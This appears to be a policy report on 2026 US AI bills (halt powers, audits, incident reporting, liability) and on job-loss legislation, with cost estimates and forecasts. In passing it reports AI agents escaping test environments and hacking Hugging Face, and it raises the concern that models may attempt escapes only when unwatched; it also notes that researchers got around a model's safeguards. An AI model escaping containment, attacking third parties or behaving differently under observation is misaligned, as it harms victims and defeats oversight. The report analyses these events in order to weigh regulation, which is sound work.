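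The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could then sue without relying only on older laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have imposed a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but that penalty would not compensate victims. Liability has other supporters in Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft to help people sue AI developers, released on the same day as a framework on catastrophic risks from the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat.

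The SAFE AI Act draft, the strictest of these proposals, would also be slow to start. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months, which would be September 2028 if Congress enacted the bill in March 2027. The July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write the main rules and developers a year to publish their safety plans and hire an auditor, so with the same enactment date the developers' duties would have begun in March 2028.

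The delay has a practical justification, since CAISI would have to write safety standards and find evaluators to place inside several companies, and the Commerce Department took thirteen months to finish one rule under the CHIPS Act. But for a year and a half, the Secretary could stop a model without the test results that the rest of the law was meant to supply. Halt orders in that period would depend on what developers chose to disclose, on voluntary testing, or on a disaster already under way.

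Any of these bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, but can reuse the existing text.

### The SI Force

The White House has moved towards mandatory safety checks while opposing a law that would require them. In early June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day federal review. By August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand were asking the administration for its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

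The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. This is close to one of the FRONTIER Act's main duties, and it would apply at least a year sooner than the same duty under a new statute.

No statute expressly allows the White House to order an AI company to hire an auditor, so the legal basis for such an order is uncertain. President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in national emergencies, to make developers report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A compulsory audit would go further than a report, and a company could challenge it in court. But a developer that wants federal contracts, or wants its next model to pass the government's review, has good reasons to comply anyway.

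Arguing against a new law in September, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, made the related argument that panic about AI distracts from laws that already apply. This objection has merit, because breaking into another company's computers is a federal crime and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety.

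The objection is weaker for agents that escape. The main federal law on hacking punishes intentional access, and a developer can truthfully say it never intended its agents to attack anyone. Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred and seldom requires a developer to report an escape that hurt nobody. Enforcing existing laws more strictly might address many of the harms people already suffer, but it would not create the testing or reporting duties in the new bills.

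Executive action probably relieves some pressure for a statute, mainly on Republican leaders, who can say the president is handling the problem. It has not discouraged sponsors of legislation. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sponsors of the June draft used the voluntary review as a reason to legislate, pointing out that many people doubted whether the law could keep up. Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so it would continue.

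The best argument for a statute here is continuity. The Commerce Department dropped some of its own conditions on CHIPS grants after a change of president, and a future White House could do the same to the audit deadline. The deadline might still make a later law easier to carry out. If every major developer already had an outside auditor, Congress would have less reason to delay an audit duty by 18 months.

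### Incidents, new models and the midterms

The incidents explain less of the change than the timing suggests, because much of the bills' text predates them. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had striking abilities in cybersecurity, according to LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI. A new model, rather than an accident, brought the two parties together on the June draft, which included incident reporting and outside audits. The July bill included a halt power before anyone could have written one in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

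The midterms better explain why preemption disappeared. Democrats and safety groups had opposed it since June 4, yet it was still in the FRONTIER Act during the September alarm and in Anthropic's draft in October. After Democrats won both chambers, they needed to offer less for Republican support, and none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Party politics was not the only factor, since Maloy, a Republican, wanted room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The incidents may also have influenced some voters, so the election may not have been an entirely separate cause.

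The demand for government testing has a stronger connection to the incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained of companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Sponsors will cite any recent event that helps their bill, so her statement doesn't prove that the incidents prompted the demand. But testing does fit the problem, because evaluators who tested a model before its developer used it internally might have noticed the danger.

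The limits on automated research fit the incidents much less well, because slower growth in capabilities would not have kept a particular set of agents inside a test environment. The limits address the experts' warnings and the rapid improvement of the models. Beyer cited both the incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons for urgency.

Comparing the July FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act draft also exaggerates how far Congress has moved, because different people wrote them. The members most worried about AI tend to write the strictest bills, and a new bill from them is not evidence that anyone else has changed position. The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these proposals that existed before and after the September warnings, and its revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

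Republican sponsorship has shrunk as well. The July bill had three Republican sponsors. Obernolte, who led it, has not formally joined Trahan's revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues call it the only bipartisan bill of the three.

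## What a bill answering mass AI job loss would contain

The AI safety bills in Congress would provide no money to people who lose their jobs to AI. Leaders who needed an emergency bill after mass layoffs would instead have to draw on one nearly complete bill on unemployment benefits, several competing proposals to tax the AI industry, and some smaller bills on data and training. Democrats alone had roughly half a dozen rival approaches to AI by August 2026, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

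### Wyden's unemployment bill

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, 2026. Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren are co-sponsors. The bill expands an earlier proposal by Wyden, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), which means much of it predates the current alarm about AI.

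The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would set minimum standards for state unemployment insurance. Benefits would have to last at least 26 weeks and replace 75 percent of a worker's earnings, up to a state maximum no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have until January 1, 2028, to comply.

Congress would enforce these standards through the federal unemployment tax, which employers pay on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay at a rate of 6 percent. A credit cuts the tax from $420 a worker to $42 if the state's programme meets federal standards. A state that rejected Wyden's minimums would therefore raise taxes on its own employers.

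The cap could sharply limit benefits for the people AI seems most likely to displace. In a state with an average wage of $900 a week, the maximum benefit could be as low as $600. A cook who had earned $500 a week would then get $375, or 75 percent of the old wage, while a programmer who had earned $2,500 would get $600, or 24 percent. The same programmer would have received $835 in Mississippi under the 2020 rules.

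Benefits would also last longer when unemployment was high. Press reports, including Blake's, say they could last 52 weeks once the rate reached 8.5 percent. That may understate the proposal, because the earlier version added 52 weeks to the 26 weeks of regular benefits, for a total of 78 (Office of Senator Bennet, *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, current law adds only 13 or 20 weeks, and the federal government normally pays half the cost. Under Wyden's bill, it would pay the full cost.

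The bill would also include a jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others who can't claim regular unemployment insurance. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week and included people looking for their first job. Covering first-time jobseekers could matter more than the extra weeks of benefits if AI mainly slows the hiring of young workers, since people who were never hired have no layoff to claim for.

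The other addition is a Transition Wages programme for workers who retrain after being displaced by AI. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call article that described up to two years of income support.

Wyden put the financing in a separate tax package. It would end several tax breaks for data centers, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. It would also create an excise tax on data center operators. An August white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) argued that the tax breaks were unnecessary because companies were already building on a massive scale. With two separate bills, Congress could easily pass the benefits and leave the taxes for later.

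Both proposals are still drafts. In October Blake said the unemployment bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Finance Committee, but Democrats will control the Senate from January, and Wyden is in line to chair the committee. The committee handles both taxes and unemployment insurance, so most of this material would also suit budget reconciliation. President Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

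### Casar's token tax and Kelly's fund

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in early August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs. Each company would pay the higher of two taxes, one based on the value of the tokens it sells (the small units of data that AI models process) and the other on its revenue from AI products.

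*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax of 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of revenue, whichever is larger. Those rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5 percent and would rise with unemployment. At the starting rates, a company with $10 billion in token value and $10 billion in taxable revenue would owe $300 million, the tax on its revenue. It would owe the token tax instead only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its revenue, which could happen if it sold them cheaply as part of a larger package.

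Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to tax because the developer may sell nothing. Casar's bill would tax the company that deploys such a model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax officials would have to establish why a company had adopted the model, and a bank that later cut staff could say it had only wanted faster service.

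The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools for work such as building housing and caring for children and older people.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) describes a federal trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund, financed by the companies that benefit most from AI. The fund would support training, apprenticeships, national service jobs and stronger unemployment benefits. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under two Democratic presidents, says in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) that expanding national service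 could give work experience to young people whom AI is squeezing out of entry-level jobs.

Other members would tax the industry differently. The table uses figures from Osmonbekov and from Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Rate or expected yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casar | Tokens or AI revenue | From 2 or 3 percent, rising with unemployment |
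| Wyden | Gross receipts of data center operators | Also ends several tax breaks |
| Representative Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by data centers with over 1 megawatt of capacity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $1.76 billion a year |
| Senator Mark Warner | No new tax, but ends bonus depreciation for data centers | No rate |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 50 percent, once, with Americans receiving shares |

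Tax specialists with different politics doubt that a special tax on AI is the right approach. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, expect it to slow adoption and raise too little to solve the country's debt problem. They would tax capital income more heavily in general, since most of AI's gains are likely to go to owners. The Tax Foundation also prefers taxing profits, and warns that Wyden's and Warner's plans could push data centers abroad. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute opposes blocking data centers but supports ending their subsidies. His agreement on subsidies makes removing tax breaks the most likely of these measures to win votes outside the Democratic Party.

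### Bills on data and training

Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills aimed explicitly at AI's effects on work. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* found that they had two main priorities, better data and training:

- the AI Workforce Training Act
- the Economy of the Future Commission Act
- the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act
- the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act
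- the AI Workforce PREPARE Act
- the Workforce of the Future Act

The PREPARE Act, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and provide for a study of a rapid retraining programme. The Training Act, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, would give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. Because employers would claim the credit for people still on their payroll, it would do little for anyone already laid off.

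GovAI asks whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrived quickly. It also doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. It thinks a fuller response would strengthen unemployment insurance, as bills from Wyden and Kelly have since proposed.

Training has broad support. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls skills the most powerful defense against technological disruption. But Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, object that earlier programmes did little for the people they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else. (Gramm is the former senator who opposed stricter bank rules before the September 11 attacks.)

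The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which retrained workers who had lost jobs to imports, partly supports each side. Mathematica's 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants earned less than similar workers over the following four years. Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose applications went to stricter and more lenient officials, and found that those admitted to the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Hyman's method better accounts for the fact that people with worse prospects are more likely to apply, so Solon and Gramm's claim seems too strong. But the benefit takes years to appear, so retraining doesn't help much in an emergency.

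Robert Litan of Brookings proposes another approach, transition insurance, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026). In 2001 he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed a related scheme, wage insurance, which would have paid displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs half the difference in earnings, up to $10,000 a year. Unlike unemployment benefits, wage insurance pays people only once they are working again.

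### A model emergency bill and a deliberate one

Suppose unemployment rises to 8.5 percent within a year, the public blames AI, and congressional leaders have three weeks to write a law. Both columns of this table are hypothetical. The first combines measures Congress has used before, and the second shows what Congress could do with two or three years to prepare.

| Title | Emergency bill (hypothetical) | Deliberate bill (hypothetical) |
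| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | A flat $300 a week on top of state benefits for 26 weeks, and up to 52 extra weeks of benefits | Benefits based on former wages, higher state maximums and new computer systems |
| Aid to states | One payment, divided mainly by population | Grants that grow with each state's job losses |
| Employer support | Federal money for work-sharing | Work-sharing in every state, and wage insurance |
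| Public jobs | Grants to cities and nonprofits that can hire at once | A standing agency with approved projects and trained staff |
| Limits on layoffs | No layoffs for six months at companies that take aid | Longer notice of mass layoffs at all large employers, with disclosure of AI's role |
| Financing | Borrowing, and an instruction to the president to propose a charge on AI companies later | A tax that is already in force when the layoffs begin |

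Congress added flat weekly supplements to unemployment benefits in both recent crises. The Recovery Act of February 2009 added $25 a week, paid entirely by the federal government, and the U.S. Department of Labor (2009) announced the increase nine days after the law took effect. The model bill adds $300 a week because Congress chose that amount in December 2020 and again in March 2021.

The extra weeks of unemployment benefits also have a precedent. In July 2010, with unemployment around 9.5 percent, Congress restored a programme that gave long-term jobless workers up to 73 weeks of federal benefits after 26 weeks of state benefits. The Senate vote was 59 to 39 and the House vote 272 to 152, according to SHRM's *President Obama Signs Unemployment Benefits Extension* (2010). The programme had lapsed in early June, and some people faced a wait of several more weeks after the vote for the benefits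 they had missed.

A benefits title would probably need to cover health insurance too. Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme, because workers who lose employer coverage must either pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own or buy a private plan. Under the Recovery Act, the government paid 65 percent of the cost of keeping a former employer's plan, and in 2021 it paid the full cost for six months.

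The obvious model for aid to states is the $150 billion in the CARES Act. Congress divided most of it by population but guaranteed each state at least $1.25 billion, so Wyoming received more than $2,000 per resident and California less than $400. That was tolerable in a pandemic that reached every state. AI layoffs might fall mainly on states with many office and software jobs, in which case a formula chosen for speed would send much of the money elsewhere.

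Work-sharing fits AI layoffs better than another Paycheck Protection Program would. An employer that needs a fifth less labour cuts everyone's hours by a fifth instead of dismissing a fifth of the staff, and the workers collect a fifth of their normal unemployment benefit. The CARES Act reimbursed states for the whole cost, and Wyden's draft has a section on work-sharing. But work-sharing is designed for cases where the hours will return, and an employer that has automated the work would only be postponing the dismissals.

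President Roosevelt created the Civil Works Administration, the fastest American public jobs programme, in November 1933, and it employed about four million people by the following January. Much of the work was manual, such as repairing roads and schools. Edwards suggests letting people choose public employment instead of benefits, starting with a larger AmeriCorps (the national service programme) and temporary jobs such as census work. These jobs would suit more laid-off office workers than construction would, but they probably wouldn't match their old pay.

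To limit layoffs, Congress could copy its pandemic aid to airlines. The CARES Act gave airlines, cargo carriers and contractors up to $32 billion for payroll and barred involuntary furloughs until September 30, 2020. The limit worked while the aid lasted, but on October 1, American and United began furloughing about 32,000 people. Congress has never banned layoffs at companies that receive no aid, although Italy did so for much of 2020 and 2021. The closest federal rule is a 1988 law that requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff.

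The bill's financing section copies the 2008 bank rescue's clause on recovering losses, which never produced a charge on the banks. A charge on AI companies written the same way might well fail too, since they would have years to lobby against it and the benefits would already have gone out.

### What the supplement would cost

In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed and the rate was 4.0 percent, which implies a labour force of about 172 million. A rise to 8.5 percent would add 4.5 percent of that, or roughly 7.7 million people. If all of them received $300 a week for 26 weeks, the supplement would cost

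7.7 million × $300 × 26 = about $60 billion.

The calculation works even if individuals find jobs sooner, as long as the rate stays at 8.5 percent and others take their place.

The actual cost could be much higher or lower. Congress would not limit the supplement to people who lost their jobs after a certain date, so everyone on benefits would get it. If all 14.6 million unemployed people received it, the cost would be about $114 billion. But in ordinary times only about three in ten unemployed Americans receive benefits. At that rate the supplement would cost $34 billion, and most unemployed people would get nothing. A $600 supplement, like the one in 2020, would double these costs.

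Extending unemployment benefits by 52 weeks would cost nearly $20 billion for every million workers who used all the additional weeks, assuming the average state benefit of late 2019, $378 a week.

None of the narrow taxes would come close to paying for this in time. A year of revenue from Salinas's electricity tax would cover the $300 supplement for 7.7 million people for about five days. A 3 percent tax on AI revenue would require $2 trillion of taxable sales to raise $60 billion. Casar's rate would be higher by then, but even a 10 percent tax would require $600 billion. A tax passed during the crisis would also bring in little money in its first months.

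Congress would therefore borrow, as it did in 2008 and 2020. If AI made the economy more productive, some of the money would return as higher tax revenue. But the Congressional Budget Office already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, so its forecasts would improve only if AI added more than that. Patel and Gordon's point about capital applies here too, because the government taxes income from capital more lightly than wages. It would therefore collect less from a boom that replaced workers than from one that raised their pay.

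### If the shock is a crash in AI investment

A crash in AI investment would also cost jobs, at first mainly in construction, chipmaking and technology. The benefits title of the model bill could stay as it is, because unemployment insurance doesn't depend on why a worker was laid off. The financing would have to change. Under Casar's bill, the tax rate would rise with unemployment just as the companies paying it lost revenue. Wyden's tax on data center receipts would raise less as demand for the centers fell.

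Companies would also ask for a rescue. Asad Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* proposes requiring a return for the public in exchange for any rescue, building public computing from stranded data centers, and creating a new regulator.

Congress knows how to secure a public return. The 2008 law required most sellers of bad assets to give the Treasury warrants, and the government later took shares in Intel in exchange for grants. Setting the price is harder. The Congressional Oversight Panel estimated that the Treasury overpaid for its early rescue investments, and an AI developer whose investors had just fled would also be hard to value.

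The case for rescuing AI companies is less clear. Banks hold people's deposits and make their payments, so one bank's failure can quickly endanger others. If an AI developer failed, its customers could often switch to a competitor. The case for public money would be stronger if banks and insurers had lent so much for data centers that defaults threatened them too. Most of the aid would then go to financial companies, and conditions written for AI developers would not apply to them.

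The executive branch could not easily rescue an AI company on its own. The Dodd-Frank Act limits the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to programmes open to many borrowers, which rules out a loan designed for one company. The Treasury's power to buy assets under the 2008 bailout law expired in 2010. A targeted rescue would probably need a new statute, which would let Congress set terms before the money went out.

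Bankruptcy is the main alternative to a congressional rescue of data center owners. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use, and many of them failed. Investors then bought control of Global Crossing, whose undersea network had cost billions of dollars, for $250 million. The cables kept working under new owners without a rescue from Congress. Data centers could change hands in the same way.

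Ramzanali's public computing plan would make the government one of the buyers of computing capacity, which it could get cheaply in a crash and offer to universities or public agencies. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, whereas fibre cable lasts for decades, so a data centre's building and power connection might be worth more to the public than its chips. The government would also need money for electricity and staff every year, and a crisis bill could easily fund the purchase but not these running costs.

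The new regulator would take the longest to set up. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. A rescue bill could legally create an agency within weeks, but the terms of the rescue would have to protect the public until the agency was ready.

### Would ordinary unemployment insurance be enough?

Some analysts think AI-specific programmes are a mistake. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours simple remedies, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

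Their best evidence is again Trade Adjustment Assistance. The Labor Department had to certify that foreign trade had contributed to a group's layoffs before anyone in the group could get help. Many workers never applied, and the department stopped certifying new groups in July 2022, when its authority lapsed. The cause of an AI layoff would be even harder to establish, because there may be no closed factory or import to point to. Transition Wages is the only part of Wyden's bill that would need such a test.

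But the present system would give little or nothing to many of the people AI might affect. North Carolina pays benefits for as few as 12 weeks. Freelancers and people seeking their first job usually get nothing, and state maximums leave professionals with a small share of their former pay. The argument for ordinary unemployment insurance is convincing only if the system is repaired, and most of the repairs take time, which is a reason to start before the layoffs. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for waiting. Better benefits would also help in an ordinary recession, so the money would not be wasted if AI displaced few people.

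Solon and Gramm fear that a larger safety net would idle millions of workers. The 2020 supplement did little to reduce employment, but that is weak evidence about how two years of benefits would affect people who cannot return to their old jobs.

### If the jobs do not come back

The opposite objection is that temporary benefits are unsuited to permanent job loss. A worker could draw 78 weeks of benefits under the 2025 version of Wyden's bill and still find no work when they ran out.

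In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes two systems. If AI causes only brief unemployment, an "AI Adjustment Insurance" would provide longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If it causes large and lasting joblessness, the government would move towards a guaranteed income and put less effort into getting people back to work. The concern that benefits discourage work matters less when there are too few jobs.

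Anthropic, which would be among the companies paying for such a system, has published a similar sequence. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, Anthropic mainly proposes investment accounts that give people a share in AI's gains when unemployment is about 5 percent. At 10 percent, it mainly proposes longer and more uniform unemployment insurance, and above historical peaks it suggests new ways of redistributing income. At the model bill's 8.5 percent, this plan would still rely mostly on insurance.

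Paying $1,000 a month to the 7.7 million additional unemployed people would cost about $92 billion a year, while paying it to every adult in the country would cost about $3.2 trillion. A universal income would need a large, permanent source of revenue, which Congress could not responsibly design in three weeks. Sanders's plan to take shares in AI companies is one attempt to create such a source, but it would depend on those companies staying profitable.

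In the first months, legislators would not know whether the job losses were temporary or permanent. Temporary benefits are the safer first step because Congress can renew them if the jobs do not return, whereas a guaranteed income would be very hard to withdraw if they did. But renewal is an unreliable substitute for a permanent programme. Congress created emergency unemployment benefits in June 2008 and kept extending them until December 2013, when it let them end and about 1.3 million people lost their payments at once.

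## Which AI safety provisions would survive

The crisis laws of 1938 to 2020 suggest five questions to ask about any safety provision in a hurried bill:

- **Is the text ready?** Leaders with three weeks to write a law copy what exists, as negotiators did in 2020 with the oversight bodies of 2008.
- **Does it answer the harm in the news?** Congress added safety review for new drugs in 1938 because an untested medicine had just killed people.
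- **Can an existing agency start within weeks?** State unemployment offices could pay everyone an extra $600 in 2020 but could not limit it to each worker's old wage, and the wage limit failed.
- **Do the costs fall late, or on weak opponents?** Shipowners had years to fit double hulls. Senator Kefauver's patent limits would have cut drug companies' profits much sooner.
- **Can it travel on a must-pass bill, or as a condition on aid?** Free credit freezes became law inside a banking bill.

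### Four known outcomes

The table applies the questions to two provisions from the 2008 bank rescue and two from the drug law of 1962.

| Provision | Text ready | Answers the harm | Quick start | Late costs or weak opponents | Vehicle | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector general, 2008 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Ban on court review, 2008 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Removed |
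| Proof that drugs work, 1962 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Survived |
| Limits on drug prices, 1962 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Dropped |

The Treasury wanted the ban on court review as a power for itself, but the ban had to get through the same Congress as the safeguards. Although it was somewhat relevant to the panic, since lawsuits might have slowed the rescue, it failed because the Treasury needed the votes of members who opposed it. The inspector general's office had no head until December 2008, two months after the law passed, but the provision creating it survived because hardly anyone wanted to defend spending $700 billion without an investigator.

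The only clear difference between the two provisions that survived and the two that failed is the strength of the opposition they faced. All four had drafted text and a bill to carry it, so these cases provide no evidence on whether either affects a provision's survival.

The four cases also cannot confirm the test, because its five questions were drawn from them and others like them, and it is easy to find five questions that fit four known outcomes. A fairer check is a law that wasn't used to write the questions, such as the aviation security act of November 2001, which made airport screeners federal employees. The text was new, no agency existed to employ the screeners, and House Republican leaders wanted to keep private contractors. The test would have given federal screening poor odds, but it passed, probably because it responded so directly to the hijackings.

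So how closely a provision matches the harm and how strongly it is opposed deserve the most weight in predicting whether it passes. Whether an agency can start quickly seems to matter more for what the provision achieves than for whether it passes.

### Forecasts for eight provisions

These forecasts assume that Congress passes a major law within six months of the shock. A dangerous incident means one that investigators trace to an American frontier model and that kills dozens of people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Mass job loss means unemployment of about 8.5 percent, with most people blaming AI. Each figure is the chance that the law includes a binding version of the provision or, in the first row, new funding.

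| Provision | After a dangerous incident (inference) | After mass job loss (inference) | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research funding | 80% | 35% | Cheap, and CAISI already exists |
| Incident reporting | 75% | 10% | Plenty of text and little cost |
| Emergency halt power | 65% | 5% | Answers an incident directly, but has nothing to do with layoffs |
| Independent audits | 50% | 10% | Text is ready, but the office is not |
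| Whistleblower protection | 40% | 20% | Easy to run, but few members insist on it |
| Approval before release | 15% | 5% | The president and the developers oppose it |
| Liability | 15% | 5% | Developers would fight an open-ended cost |
| Limits on automated AI research | 5% | Under 5% | New text and strong opponents |

These numbers are judgments, and any of them could be wrong by 20 percentage points. The ranking is more reliable than the figures.

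### After a dangerous incident

The government has already cut off access to frontier models once without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

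An explicit halt power would therefore formalise something officials have already done by other means, and several bills include text for it. The kill-switch bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can already do most of it, so it has little reason to fight the requirement.

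One limit on the halt power looks especially unlikely to survive. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to Representative Trahan's office. This would protect developers from improvised uses of other laws, perhaps including a repeat of the June controls. An administration in an emergency would want to keep its other options, and it could ask Congress to remove the limit by deleting a single sentence.

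Incident reporting has even more existing legal text to draw on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds reporting requirements in many of the state and international rules it compares. New York requires reports within 72 hours, while California and the European Union's code of practice set deadlines by severity. The kill-switch bill allows 15 days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write that bill's detailed rules, already collects reports of cyberattacks, so it could probably start receiving AI incident reports within weeks.

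A provision can survive without being effective. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer's reported escapes can fall because its model has been trained to stop trying, or because the model now tries "only when nobody's watching". The reports would look equally good in both cases, so reporting would work better alongside audits.

Audits are less certain to survive, because the July bill barely establishes the office that would license the outside verifiers. According to the forum post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the bill creates the new Under Secretary of Commerce in one line of its definitions. It has no section setting up the office, and it authorizes no budget and grants no special hiring power. The June draft gave similar work to CAISI, with its own budget and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The Commerce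 Secretary could at least appoint the Under Secretary without waiting for the Senate.

The audit requirement has a better chance of surviving because its costs would begin a year after enactment, and because a developer that has already hired an auditor to meet the White House's deadline has less reason to oppose it.

A rushed law would probably also keep the draft's mistakes. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supports the bill but points out that its strictest tier covers only developers with both high revenue and high spending. A research company with no revenue could therefore spend well over $10 billion without ever needing a licensed verifier. Congress could fix this by changing "and" to "or", but legislators in a hurry could miss the problem.

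Approval before release faces much stronger resistance. In late May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models a few hours before the ceremony, saying that such an order "gets in the way" of leading China, according to *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The order he signed on June 2 cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30 and expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the signed order appeared to weaken provisions industry had opposed. The review was voluntary even before those cuts, so compulsory approval would presumably meet more opposition.

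Requiring approval before release might not prevent the next incident either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, and one of the models involved had not been released. A rule on public release would have applied too late. To prevent such an attack, officials would need the power to approve the conditions for internal testing, which is more intrusive than approving releases.

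A weaker version, in which the government must test each model but cannot stop its release, has better odds, perhaps 40 percent after an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework of this kind, in which a developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would then depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute thinks government testers, with roughly five frontier developers to cover, could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

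Whistleblower protection scores well on almost every question. CSIS found it in most of the frameworks, though not in New York's law. According to DLA Piper, the June draft took its version from an existing bipartisan bill. The Labor Department already investigates retaliation complaints under more than twenty federal laws. Congress protected corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after an Enron executive's internal warnings became public. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors left the protection out in July, and a coalition of safety groups did not make it a minimum demand in September. It would probably survive if an employee had warned about the disaster beforehand, but otherwise leaders could drop it with little opposition.

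Liability needs no new agency because existing courts can enforce it, but it could cost a developer more than any fine in these bills. Congress has both strengthened and limited liability after past disasters. It strengthened liability for oil spills in 1990, after almost 17 months of bargaining. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, it limited what victims could recover from the airlines in court and created a public compensation fund instead. An AI law passed quickly might similarly limit a developer's liability.

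Limits on automated AI research are the least likely to survive because the text is only days old, CAISI could not yet enforce them, and developers would lose their fastest route to better models. Even researchers worried about rapid progress often ask for less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends that developers measure how much of their research AI is doing, in a format they could share if necessary. Congress might well require that measurement in a crisis law, and any later limit would depend on it.

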